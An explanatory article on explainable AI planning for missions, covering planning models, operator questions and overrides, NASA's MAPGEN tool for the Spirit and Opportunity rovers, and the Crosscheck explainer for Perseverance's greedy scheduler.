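# Explaining and Overriding Automated Mission Plans: What Operators Can Ask, Change and Catch

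## What a mission planner does and what an operator can ask or change

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is software that chooses and orders actions to reach stated goals within stated limits. An operator is the person who directs the planner and answers for the plan. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), the field began around 1966 with the wish to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Later planners took much of their notation from STRIPS, the 1971 program that planned for the robot Shakey. Planners have since helped to schedule the daily work of Mars rovers and route underwater vehicles on inspection missions, and armed forces are now trying them in military operations. In all these settings, the operator has to decide whether to accept the plan, usually without having followed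 how the software produced it.

### A planning problem and its solution

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) uses a small survey mission from a planning competition as an example. Two rovers are at different waypoints. Between them, they must send a lander an analysis of the rock at waypoint 0, an analysis of the soil at waypoint 2 and a photograph of an object visible from waypoint 0.

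A planning problem consists of an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a set of actions, and goals (the facts that must hold at the end). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can begin, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, to sample rock, a rover must be at the right waypoint with an empty sample store; afterwards it has the analysis and the store is full. In the notation of Aiello and Georgievski, an action *a* is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the new state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), where add(*a*) and del(*a*) are the facts it adds and deletes. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when it begins and the final state contains all the goals.

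Real missions add constraints and preferences. A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet, such as a deadline or a battery limit. A preference is a condition that makes the plan better if met, but that the operator may give up. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, described how both accumulate in Mars missions. Scientists ask for more than time, energy and data storage allow, ordinary photographs need good light, and an infrared spectrometer needs cold and darkness. In the two-rover mission, plan quality depends only on total duration. The planner found a plan of twelve actions lasting 53 units of time, in which Rover 0 collects the rock data while Rover 1 takes the photograph and then collects the soil data.

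The planning model is everything the planner assumes about the starting situation, the actions, their effects and costs, and the limits. Fox and colleagues quote the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that such a model should contain "axioms, not advice". For example, the model should state what a rover can do, without hinting at what it should do. An operator who knows rovers can then check the model without knowing how the planner works.

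### Three ways to reach a plan, and what each leaves behind

A search planner works directly on the planning model. It lists the actions possible in the current state, picks one and computes the resulting state. It repeats this until the goals are met, backtracking from dead ends. The number of possible actions grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible loading actions alone. Search planners therefore rely on heuristics, which are rough estimates of how far a state is from the goal.

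The planner's search is repeatable, and a programmer can trace it, but the trace is of little use to an operator. Magazzeni (2019) called an appeal to the heuristic value a quick and useless answer to why the planner did not do something else. The finished plan, read together with the planning model, is a much better record, because anyone can use the two to work out which actions supply preconditions for later ones. Planning researchers call this relation a causal link. Causal links show what an action contributes, but not why the search settled on that action when another would have served equally well.

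A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a task to carry out, whereas a search planner starts from goals to satisfy. The HTN model divides tasks into primitive ones, which a robot can execute directly, and compound ones, which it cannot. For each compound task, an engineer has stored one or more methods, which are rules for replacing the task with a network of smaller tasks. In this process, called task decomposition, the planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain and the resulting sequence can run from the initial state. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a ball and place it elsewhere. One method splits the mission into finding, picking and placing the ball. Picking has its own methods, and the choice between approaching and grasping depends on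 whether the ball is already close.

The record here is a decomposition tree, with the original task at the top, the chosen methods in between and the executable actions at the bottom. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) represents a solution as the actions, their ordering and this tree. An operator can read upwards from a puzzling action to the task it serves. But the tree holds only the method's name and place, and the engineer's reasons for writing the method are recorded elsewhere, if at all. The quality of the plans also depends on how well engineers write the methods. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, an HTN planner, because badly written domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. Splitting a task can also lose interactions between its parts, even where each method looks sensible alone.

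A language model generates a plan as text, which worked badly until recently. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems in PDDL, the standard formal notation for planning models. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a later revision, solved 245, and the best search planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string. It was weaker on some types of problem, such as the competition's rover problems, which resemble the survey mission above. Gemini solved 16 of those 45 problems, and the best search planner solved 34. The test also left out durations and numerical resources, which most real missions have.

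A language model is not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find a plan where one exists. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with VAL, a program that tests plans against a planning model. VAL can show that a plan works under the planning model, but not why the language model wrote it. The obvious place to look for that explanation is the reasoning text that many language models produce before they answer.

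There is good evidence against trusting that reasoning text by default. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through mazes using step-by-step records, or traces, of a standard search algorithm, so that they could check each generated trace formally. The models often produced correct paths after invalid traces. When the researchers swapped the training traces between mazes, so that each trace was unrelated to its maze, performance stayed roughly level and improved on unfamiliar types of maze. These were small models solving one kind of puzzle, and larger models vary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models by deleting reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changed. Fewer than 18% of steps mattered in general-purpose models, compared with 74–88% in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six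 tasks. None of the tasks it describes is mission planning. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the plan, and whether a given model's reasoning text does so needs testing case by case.

Hybrid systems avoid part of the problem by having a language model translate a request into a planning model, which a search planner then uses to produce the plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a hybrid using GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four test sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than GPT-5.4 solved alone. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% both alone and in the hybrid. For an operator, being able to inspect the planning model matters more than the score. If the language model mistranslates the request, the planning model will contain the mistake, and the search planner will plan as if it were correct.

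### What operators ask

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that questions tend to come up when a plan differs from what its reader expected. The 2017 roadmap by Fox and colleagues set out six questions that planners should be able to answer. Four concern the plan itself: why the planner did something, why it did not do something else, why its choice is better than the alternative, and why it cannot do a certain thing. The other two, which come up during execution, are why the operator needs to replan and why the operator does not. These six questions and the what-if questions that other researchers collected fall into four classes.

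**Why is this in the plan?** Causal links supply the basic answer, which can be informative when cause and effect are far apart. In an electricity network that Fox and colleagues describe, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would no longer have the flexibility to do so by the evening peak. In a short plan, this kind of answer is nearly worthless. An operator learns nothing from being told that Rover 0 samples the rock so that it can transmit the rock data. Fox and colleagues suspect that the person asking usually has an alternative in mind.

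An operator who asks **"Why not that?"** names an alternative, or foil, and so asks a contrastive question: why this rather than that? One way to answer is to impose the foil and plan again. If Rover 0 is not allowed to sample the rock, Rover 1 does everything and the mission takes 63 units of time, up from 53. A slower plan may still be better by another measure. The comparison also leaves out the underlying reason, which is in the mission description. Rover 0 cannot reach waypoint 2, and only Rover 1 carries a camera that can be calibrated for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do.

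**Why can't the planner find a plan?** A search that exhausts every possibility proves that no plan exists, but people can't read the proof. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys explanations that are easier to understand. Some are "excuses", changes to the initial facts that would make the problem solvable. Another is the minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold, though they could if any one were dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) applies minimal conflicts to goals. In its example, a parent plans an afternoon of shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Cooking and the match both need the evening, so those two goals form a minimal conflict and shopping is irrelevant. A larger version with 19 goals had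 224 minimal conflicts, so a person or program has to choose which ones to show.

**What would a change rule out?** An operator who wants dinner cooked needs to know which other goal to drop, which here is the match. Fouilhé and colleagues compute such answers from minimal corrections, the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. Smith's example from Mars is the question of what would happen if an activity waited until 4 pm. A useful reply would trace how the delay affects later activities, for example by leaving the rover unable to photograph a rock in direct sunlight.

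Fouilhé and colleagues gathered their question types by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company, which is evidence that users want to ask them. In their pilot study with lay users, however, many participants struggled to think of any questions, so the team added a component to suggest some. Familiarity with the domain seems to matter. According to earlier work cited in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people who know a domain well more often ask "why" about a specific part of the plan than "how" or "what" about the whole.

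### What operators can change

An override is any operator decision that replaces the planner's. Overrides differ in how much of the plan they affect and how long they last.

The most direct way for an operator to change a plan is to move, add or remove an action. The software then has to recheck the plan, because even a small edit can break a causal link. If an operator moves Rover 0's return to waypoint 1 ahead of the rock sample, the rover will be in the wrong place to take the sample. An operator can also lock the parts of a plan that are right and let the planner rearrange the rest. Smith wanted scientists to be able to keep three activities, require one of them to finish before 4 pm, and leave everything else open. He noted that existing planning languages made such requests awkward to express.

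Changing a constraint or a goal has wider effects than moving an action. A deadline of 50 units would rule out the 53-unit survey plan, and the planner would have to find a shorter one or report failure. The change can also carry over into later plans, whereas a moved action may be lost the next time the planner runs. If an operator makes the same edit every morning, the planning model is probably missing a constraint.

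An operator can always reject a plan outright, but this gives the planner very little information, because the objection could be to the route, the timing or the whole purpose of the mission. Smith proposed that the planner offer several plans that differ in substance, so that people could react to parts of each. He presented this as a research challenge, since the planner would need some idea of which differences its users might care about. Researchers use the term "mixed-initiative planning" when a person and software both make and revise decisions in this way.

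### What an explanation is for

Suppose the operator learns that Rover 1 collects the soil because Rover 0 cannot reach waypoint 2. If the operator only wants to understand the plan, this explanation is enough. If they want to improve it, they now know that swapping the rovers won't work and can look for savings elsewhere. If they looked at yesterday's images, they may know that Rover 0 *can* reach waypoint 2, in which case the explanation has helped them find an error in the planning model.

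Research has mostly served the first two purposes. Fouilhé and colleagues treat explanations as a way to help people decide what they want, which fits Smith's account of scientists who start the day without knowing what is achievable. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that people need explanations because they cannot compute as much as a planner and may hold a different model of the task. Their formal method addresses the second problem by changing the person's model until the planner's choice makes sense, which is appropriate only if the planner's model is correct. To find a mistake in that model, the operator needs to see the specific assumption behind a choice, stated plainly enough to compare with the world. An explanation such as "The alternative takes ten units longer" does not give the operator that assumption.

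### Correct under the model, wrong in the world

VAL, causal links and minimal conflicts all take the planning model as given. The simplest models assume that the planner knows the initial state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that only the planned actions change anything, none of which is true on Mars. Smith lists a rover's battery charge, its position, the terrain, dust devils, sunlight, and the time and energy each activity will use as sources of uncertainty. A plan can pass every check and still fail if any of these differs from what the model assumed.

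Fox and colleagues describe how software caught such a failure in an underwater vehicle's long inspection plan. The plan included a trip from waypoint 32 to waypoint 36 at time 401. At time 215, while inspecting something else, the vehicle detected that the two waypoints were not connected. ROSPlan, the software that dispatched the plan, had listed the fixed facts on which the planned actions depended, including that connection, so it could raise the alarm long before the trip was due. If the operator asked why to replan now, ROSPlan could also identify the fact that had changed and the later action that had become impossible.

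The method can catch a problem only if someone has put the relevant fact into the model. Baier, Keane and colleagues include events outside the model, such as side effects of a system's own actions, among the open problems for explanation in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. If the vehicle's thrusters stirred up silt that blocked its camera's view, and the model had no entry for silt, the connections between waypoints would all still hold and the list would show no problem.

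## MAPGEN: daily plans for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers

A plan can satisfy its planning model and still be one nobody wants to carry out. The people who planned each day's activities for Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers NASA landed on Mars in January 2004, dealt with this problem throughout the mission. They used MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator), which Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe in *MAPGEN* as the first AI planning tool for operating a rover on another planet.

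*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (2005) is the fullest account of how people used MAPGEN. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who helped build the system, wrote it while both rovers were still working. They describe what they saw during development and operations, but report no controlled comparison and give no counts of how often operators used each feature.

### The daily task

A Martian day, or sol, lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds, and the mission team aimed to send each rover new commands every sol. The team wanted to wait for the latest data from Mars but had to finish the commands before the next chance to transmit. During the original mission, this left 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground.

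Scientists and engineers first used the new data to work out the state of the rover and its surroundings. The scientists then chose observations for the next sol. They knew only roughly what resources would be available, and the mission encouraged them to request more than the rover could carry out so that no capacity would go to waste. Their requests then had to be combined with engineering tasks, such as testing a heater, in a detailed schedule that stayed within the rover's resource limits and complied with the flight rules, which protect the rover and its instruments.

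A person called the Tactical Activity Planner did this job and is the operator in this case. The operator presented the finished plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, ideally, accepted it with minor changes. The operator had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity. After that, the team turned the plan into low-level commands, checked them and sent them to Mars.

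The builders decided against a system that takes in goals and automatically returns a complete plan. In early tests, operators found such plans too difficult to analyse in the time they had. The builders also saw no practical way to include everything that made a plan good in the planning model. Scientists had views about which cuts would do the least harm. A good plan also had to have an acceptable pattern of energy use over the sol and be simple enough to turn into commands.

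### A plan editor joined to a constraint engine

Spacecraft teams had traditionally planned by hand, using software mainly to simulate plans and flag broken rules. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) already had an editor of this kind, APGEN, and the mission required MAPGEN to use it as the front end. APGEN displayed the activities and calculated their resource use by simulating the plan from start to finish. But it stored every activity at a specific time and could not represent a constraint between two activities, so it could not help fix the problems it detected.

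MAPGEN's ability to reason about constraints came from EUROPA, a planning framework from NASA's Ames Research Center. EUROPA represents the start, end and other details of an activity as variables connected by constraints. For example, if a camera heater must run for 25 minutes, its start time can stay open as long as its end comes 25 minutes later. MAPGEN kept the APGEN and EUROPA databases separate but synchronised, so a change could begin in either one.

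Ai-Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With a passive editor, the operator can schedule the picture for any time and learns afterwards if the choice breaks a constraint. In MAPGEN, when the operator tried to drag the picture outside the permitted period, it stopped at the edge.

Engineers had written some of the constraints into the planning model, including the flight rule that the arm must not move while the rover is driving. Scientists added others each day, such as a request for several measurements of atmospheric haze at least 30 minutes apart. APGEN's interface had no convenient place to enter these requests, so the builders made a separate tool, the Constraint Editor.

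The planner added the remaining constraints itself. When a rule forbade two activities from overlapping but either could go first, the planner picked an order arbitrarily. Bresina and colleagues call these orderings "expedient constraints". MAPGEN's screen did not show them, so an operator could run into a limit that no scientist or engineer had asked for.

### Simple temporal networks

EUROPA kept track of time with a simple temporal network, a structure from *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991). The variables are time points, such as the start or end of an activity, and each constraint sets a minimum and maximum for the difference between two of them. One time point serves as a fixed origin, so a clock time can also be expressed as a difference. The network is "simple" because each pair of time points has only one allowed interval. Requiring one activity to come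 either before or after another would take two intervals, so the planner had to choose an order first.

Suppose that a spectrometer reading may start no earlier than 10:00 and lasts 45 minutes. An image must follow at least 30 minutes after the reading ends, and the image must start by 11:00. Let O be the origin at 10:00, S and E the start and end of the reading, and I the start of the image. In minutes, the requirements that matter are:

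| Requirement | Inequality | Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image starts by 11:00 | I − O ≤ 60 | O → I | 60 |
| The image starts at least 30 minutes after the reading ends | E − I ≤ −30 | I → E | −30 |
| The reading lasts at least 45 minutes | S − E ≤ −45 | E → S | −45 |
| The reading starts no earlier than 10:00 | O − S ≤ 0 | S → O | 0 |

The arrows form a loop from O back to O. Adding the four inequalities cancels every term on the left and leaves 0 ≤ 60 − 30 − 45 + 0, or 0 ≤ −15, which is impossible. A loop whose weights add up to less than zero is a negative cycle, and the size of its total is the amount by which the requirements conflict. Here the image could start at 11:15 at the earliest, 15 minutes too late.

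A simple temporal network has a solution if and only if it contains no negative cycle. The sum above proves that a network with a negative cycle has no solution. Dechter and colleagues show that without a negative cycle, there is a shortest path from the origin to each time point, and the lengths of those paths form a valid schedule. Standard shortest-path algorithms can therefore check a network quickly, which suits a tool that must respond while someone is editing.

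Together, the four requirements are a minimal conflict, which researchers in this field also call a "nogood".

If the deadline moves to 11:30, the loop adds up to +15 and the plan has 15 minutes of slack. The reading can then start at any time from 10:00 to 10:15, and the image at any time from 11:15 to 11:30. Every time in these ranges belongs to some valid schedule, but choosing a time for one activity can narrow the range for the other. If the reading starts at 10:10, for example, the image can't start before 11:25.

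### Moving and adding activities

MAPGEN kept this slack in its plans. The screen showed one of a family of valid schedules, and the operator could switch to another by dragging an activity within its permitted range. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move. When the operator let go, MAPGEN adjusted any other activities that no longer fitted.

It adjusted them as little as possible. MAPGEN stored a reference schedule and kept it matched to the latest version of the plan. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes the procedure. The software takes each time point in turn and keeps its reference time if that is still allowed. Otherwise it uses the nearest allowed time, then updates the allowed times for the remaining points. In the example with the 11:30 deadline, suppose that the reading is at 10:00 and the image at 11:20.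 Dragging the reading to 10:10 would shift the image to 11:25. An image already at 11:28 would not move. The planner also favoured small changes when it chose the order of activities, so an operator could sketch a rough plan, ask for a complete one and expect to recognise the result.

A constrained move respected the orderings that the planner had chosen. If the planner had put a drive before some arm work, dragging the drive later pushed the arm work later too, and the two could not swap places. To swap them, the operator needed a super-move, which suspended those orderings until the move was over. According to an earlier draft by Bresina and colleagues, a super-move was a small replanning operation. MAPGEN removed the activity from the plan and then looked for a valid position close to where the operator had dropped it. If it found none, it left the plan unchanged.

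Requests that were not yet in the plan waited in a separate window, the "hopper". Operators could bring them in with three commands that left different amounts of the work to the planner:

- "Plan all" left everything to the planner, which searched for a plan with as much science as possible.
- "Plan selected goals" took a set of requests chosen by the operator and fitted them into the existing plan wherever the constraints allowed.
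- "Place selected goals" worked on a single activity. The operator suggested a time, and the planner looked for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as it could manage.

Bresina and colleagues call this range of options adjustable automation. Operators could also move activities from the plan back to the hopper.

The planner had to respond quickly, so it did not search every possibility. It limited the search effort for each activity according to the activity's priority, and rejected the activity if the search exceeded that limit. With more time, the planner might have found a place for a rejected activity, so the correct answer to "why isn't it in the plan?" would sometimes have been that the search had reached its limit.

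### Why operators rarely used "plan all"

"Plan all" was built to include as many observations as possible, and its plans came close to the optimal number. Operators nevertheless rarely used it, and Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans tended to have no intuitive structure, which made them difficult to explain at the approval meeting. They were also often suboptimal by standards that the planning model and the priorities left out.

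Operators more often used "plan selected goals", adding a few requests at a time. Repeating this gave much the same result as "plan all", according to the builders, but operators found it more intuitive. They could understand and adjust the plan as it grew, and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment in case time ran out.

The builders' observations cannot show how much each reason mattered. Operators were willing to spend extra effort to reach a similar plan by steps they could follow, which suggests that understanding mattered a good deal, but they also made adjustments along the way. A better explanation would have helped an operator defend a good plan that looked odd. It would not have made scientists like a plan that ignored their preferences, although it might have helped the operator notice what was missing.

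Others at NASA describe the same pattern of use. In a 2013 talk, *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning*, Smith listed plan editing, automatic constraint handling and a significant improvement in the amount of science among MAPGEN's successes. Among the bad results, Smith listed that automated planning was "rarely used". Mission staff estimated that the tool as a whole increased science by 20–40%, according to a release on SpaceNews. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the benefit probably came from the features that operators did use.

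MAPGEN's share of the planning later shrank further. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, describe the work from the viewpoint of JPL, where the operations team was based. Planning one sol's activities had at first taken up to four hours. Five years into the mission, the team began with a "skeleton plan" in an Excel spreadsheet, which often took less than 15 minutes to prepare. It set out periods for different kinds of activity and roughly estimated their energy use. Scientists then chose observations to fit those periods. By the time the activities reached MAPGEN, people had already made most of the difficult choices, and the operator mainly inspected the plan and made small corrections. Entering the constraints and finishing the activity plan took about half an hour.

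Barrett and colleagues credit this improvement to the skeleton plans and to months of experience with what a typical sol looked like. They also report that the team usually constrained science activities to run one after another, which made it easy to slide them earlier when a gap appeared but difficult to move an observation to a different sol, and people rarely asked for changes of that size.

### Why an activity would not fit

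The builders' "clearest lesson" was that MAPGEN needed to explain its behaviour better. Operators most needed to know why the planner could not do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time or move it past a certain point. Bresina and colleagues thought such explanations would have helped greatly in training and made operators more effective during the mission.

MAPGEN could already display a minimal conflict. Operators found this useful in the Constraint Editor, where a conflict involved only whole activities and the constraints that scientists had entered. During plan building, only the software's developers found it useful, for debugging, because a conflict could contain hundreds of constraints and operators on a deadline had no time to read them.

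Much of the length came from detail inside the activities. The planning model broke a spectrometer reading into steps such as moving the arm, switching on the instrument and collecting data. The reading's duration depended on those steps, so a conflict that involved the duration included all of them. More length came from the orderings MAPGEN had chosen before it knew about the new activity, which often linked small steps in different parts of the plan.

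After MAPGEN was in use, its builders worked on two ways to compress a conflict. The first replaces all the steps inside an activity with a single duration when only the duration matters. The second merges runs of durations and daily constraints, which the operator should already know about, into one item. The compressed conflict still shows the planner's hidden orderings. On examples from the mission, the two steps together typically made a conflict ten times shorter. Because a summary can itself be puzzling, Bresina and colleagues proposed letting operators expand any part of it.

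Bresina and Morris developed the idea further and tried it on a real case from the mission. An operator wanted to add a reading with one of the arm's spectrometers. It had to come before another reading with the same instrument, and both had to come before a reading with a different spectrometer. The planner had scheduled the other spectrometer to be switched on before a radio session with an orbiter.

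The original conflict contained 49 constraints. A simplified planning model brought it down to 30, and compression reduced it to nine, few enough to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The two readings needed 31,159 and 29,440 seconds, starting the other spectrometer took 220, and a gap of 420 had to follow before the radio session. That makes 61,239 seconds, but there were only 44,874 between the start of the plan and the radio session, so the plan was about four and a half hours short. This is the same kind of loop as in the example with the image, but with more links.

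The software produced a two-part explanation from the nine remaining constraints. To make room for the new reading, the existing one would have to start at least 31,159 seconds into the plan. It could currently start no later than 14,794 seconds in, because the planner had put the other spectrometer before the radio session. The software then recommended removing that spectrometer's reading, adding the new one and putting the removed reading back. This worked, and the planner moved the removed reading to after the radio session without dropping any activity.

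The explanation was useful because it identified a decision that the operator could reverse. A list of scientific constraints would have suggested that one of the observations had to be dropped, when the obstacle was an arbitrary choice by the planner.

Bresina and Morris wanted to test whether the explanations helped operators but did not, because there were very few potential participants and they were busy running missions. The software did not test its recommendations before displaying them, so a recommendation could fail because of another conflict elsewhere in the plan. The method covered only cases where the new activity's constraints conflicted with the plan immediately. It did not cover cases where an activity was too long for each of several separate gaps. Each gap would then have its own minimal conflict, and a full explanation would have to combine them. The team behind the later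 rover Perseverance built a tool, Crosscheck, to explain why its scheduler had left an activity out.

### Missing answers and controls

Operators also wanted help with trade-offs. Bresina and colleagues list three kinds of question that MAPGEN should have been able to answer:

- What would have to come out of the plan, in order of priority, to give the arm's instruments more time or let the rover drive further?
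- If a panorama does not fit as a whole, which parts of it do?
- What would have to be removed or shortened to make room for another image?

Operators cannot answer these questions from a minimal conflict alone, because it does not show the drawbacks of each possible solution. Later planning systems can answer some of them by replanning with the operator's alternative.

The most important control MAPGEN lacked was a way to express preferences. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for them to be as far apart as possible. A scientist could also allow a reading at any time from 10:00 to 15:00, but could not state a preference for noon. Operators could imitate a preference by repeatedly tightening and loosening the constraints, but this took too long. Adding preferences to the software raised problems because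 the planner needs more computing time and a rule for weighing one person's preference against another's. In *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, Bresina, Khatib and McGann (2006) therefore tested approximate methods meant to keep MAPGEN responsive.

Operators also wanted to keep the planner from changing a particular stretch of time or group of activities. They could pin individual activities in place but had no general way to limit what the software could change. They wanted to advise the planner on how to search. Sometimes they wanted to break a constraint temporarily while rearranging the plan, but MAPGEN prevented this because its constraint engine could work only with consistent plans. The builders had designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never had the chance to add it.

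NASA changed this arrangement in the tools for its next Mars missions, the Phoenix lander and the Mars Science Laboratory rover. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes the new design, which was based partly on a study in which human–computer interaction specialists observed rover operations for 90 days. The paper concludes that users needed almost complete control over where activities went, and found it disconcerting when activities jumped around for no obvious reason. In the new design, the software lists the broken constraints and tries to explain them, but does not change the plan until the user selects "Fix Violations". It then marks every activity it has moved, and the user can undo the changes.

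The new tools also let users keep a plan that breaks the rules in the planning model. Barrett and colleagues report that mission staff sometimes formally waived a flight rule because it did not apply in the circumstances, or because the spacecraft was already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. In the second case, a planner that always enforced the rule would have prevented the safer plan.

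## Crosscheck: why Perseverance's scheduler left an activity out

Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, can often see in a line or two why its scheduler left an activity out. MAPGEN's explanations were too long for operators to use. Perseverance's are shorter mainly because its scheduler makes decisions in a simpler way, but that simplicity also means it sometimes leaves out an activity that would have fitted.

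### One activity at a time

Operators enter the day's activities and constraints in a planning tool called COCPIT. They then run Copilot, a ground-based scheduler that sets when each activity starts and when the rover wakes, heats its equipment and sleeps. According to *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), the rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so its battery charges only during sleep.

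Copilot schedules activities in order of priority, fitting each one around those already placed. It never moves or removes a placed activity during the same run. Computer scientists call such a method greedy, and "non-backtracking" because it never returns to an earlier decision.

Suppose the top activity is a one-hour rock measurement that needs the rover's arm and may start any time from 10:00 to 13:00. Copilot puts it at 10:00. The next activity is a one-hour reading that also needs the arm and must start between 10:00 and 10:30. The arm is busy until 11:00, so Copilot leaves the reading out. Both would have fitted if the measurement had started at 11:00, and a planner that backtracks could have found that schedule.

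The scheduler is designed this way because the rover's computer is slow. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien estimate that the onboard scheduler's share of the processor is several thousand times slower than a typical laptop, so backtracking would take too long. The team wanted the same core method on the ground and on Mars so that operators would already know how the onboard scheduler behaved when it took over. To recover some of what is lost without backtracking, the team adjusts the priorities with a "squeaky wheel" method, which moves activities that fared badly further up the list.

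A greedy scheduler's failures are easier to explain than those of a planner that backtracks. The measurement already has a fixed time when Copilot tries to place the reading, so the full explanation is that the reading must start by 10:30 and the arm is busy until 11:00. A backtracking planner also tries other times for the measurement before it fails, and a full explanation has to cover all of them. But Copilot's explanation shows only that the reading does not fit around the activities already in place. Another arrangement might have room for both the reading and the measurement.

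### What Crosscheck shows

When an activity fails, COCPIT gives the operator a link to Crosscheck, which shows how Copilot built the schedule. At each step it shows five timelines: the activities placed so far, those still waiting, those that have failed, the energy used and the peak power. The operator can select an activity to see the schedule as it stood when Copilot tried to place that activity, along with the times each constraint allowed.

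Copilot works out those times for seven types of constraint, such as the permitted start times, the equipment the activity needs and the other activities it depends on. It then looks for times that satisfy all seven. If there are any, it checks whether the rover would have enough power and could fit in the necessary heating and sleep.

If no time satisfies all seven types, Crosscheck looks for the smallest set that clashes. It checks each type alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops as soon as it finds a clash. Seven types make only 127 possible combinations, and in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never needed a group larger than three.

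The result is a minimal conflict, as in MAPGEN. It is short because activities already in the schedule appear only as blocked-out time, so the operator does not have to follow the constraints that put them there.

Crosscheck also identifies the earlier activity that kept the failed one out of the schedule. It reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, followed by the one that failed. If the failed activity now fits, Crosscheck tries again with more of the others, and if not, with fewer. It halves the range each time, so it needs about six runs for the 40th activity on the list. This gives the "first failure step", the earliest place in the order at which the activity would have failed. The activity placed just before that step is the one that directly conflicts with the failed activity.

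The shortcut relies on each extra activity leaving less room for the failed one, but some activities make others possible. For example, an activity that needs the drill stowed may depend on an earlier one to stow it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial plan contains every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

Energy failures rarely have a single cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest users first. In one display, heating the drive system had used about 232 watt-hours and heating the arm 162, while keeping the computer awake had used only three. An operator can then try moving an activity that needs heating to a later time. The list can mislead if the battery was full at some point in the day, because it still includes energy use from before then, which did not contribute to the shortage.

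### Working through a failure

Yelamanchili and colleagues show an activity that failed because its permitted start times clashed with a rule about radio contact. Perseverance sends much of its data through orbiters that pass overhead, and the rule determines which activities can run during a pass. Crosscheck showed step two as the first failure step, and Copilot had placed a radio pass at step one. The failed activity would have fitted if Copilot had placed it first, but not once the pass was in the schedule.

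The operator could remove the clash by moving the pass, changing the radio rule or changing the permitted start times. Operators can't realistically change the pass or the rule, so Yelamanchili and colleagues conclude that the operator would change the start times. Crosscheck shows the conflict, but the operator has to know which constraint is negotiable.

The paper stops at that recommendation and gives no clock times, so this example uses invented ones to show how the repair would work. Suppose the activity lasts 30 minutes, may start between 10:00 and 10:20, and must not overlap a pass from 10:10 to 10:40. To avoid the pass, it must start by 9:40 or wait until 10:40, and both times are outside the permitted start window. If the operator extends that window to 11:00 and runs Copilot again, Copilot can schedule the activity at 10:40, provided the rover has enough energy and the equipment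 is warm.

The rerun could still fail. The first failure step shows only the earliest obstacle, and another high-priority activity might need the same camera from 10:40 to 11:10. Crosscheck would then show a later failure step with a different conflict, and the operator would have to make another change. The tool also has no information about how the wider window affects the science. If the scientists had asked for 10:00 because of the light, an image at 10:40 might be much less useful to them.

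Some failures come from a mistake in the request itself. In another of the paper's examples, an operator had required two activities to run at the same time although both needed the same equipment. No schedule could satisfy that requirement, so it had to be changed or removed.

### What test users reported

The evidence that Crosscheck helps operators comes from its designers. During development, Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which future users built plans and diagnosed failures. The team reports positive feedback and says that in most cases users could tell what to change just from the notes attached to a failed activity. Users without a scheduling background found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar and could not understand the whole display without knowing how Copilot worked.

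This is reasonable evidence that people could use the tool. But the paper doesn't report how many failures users diagnosed correctly, or compare users with and without Crosscheck. The rover had not yet landed, so the claims that Crosscheck would build trust and help operators reach the schedule they wanted were expectations.

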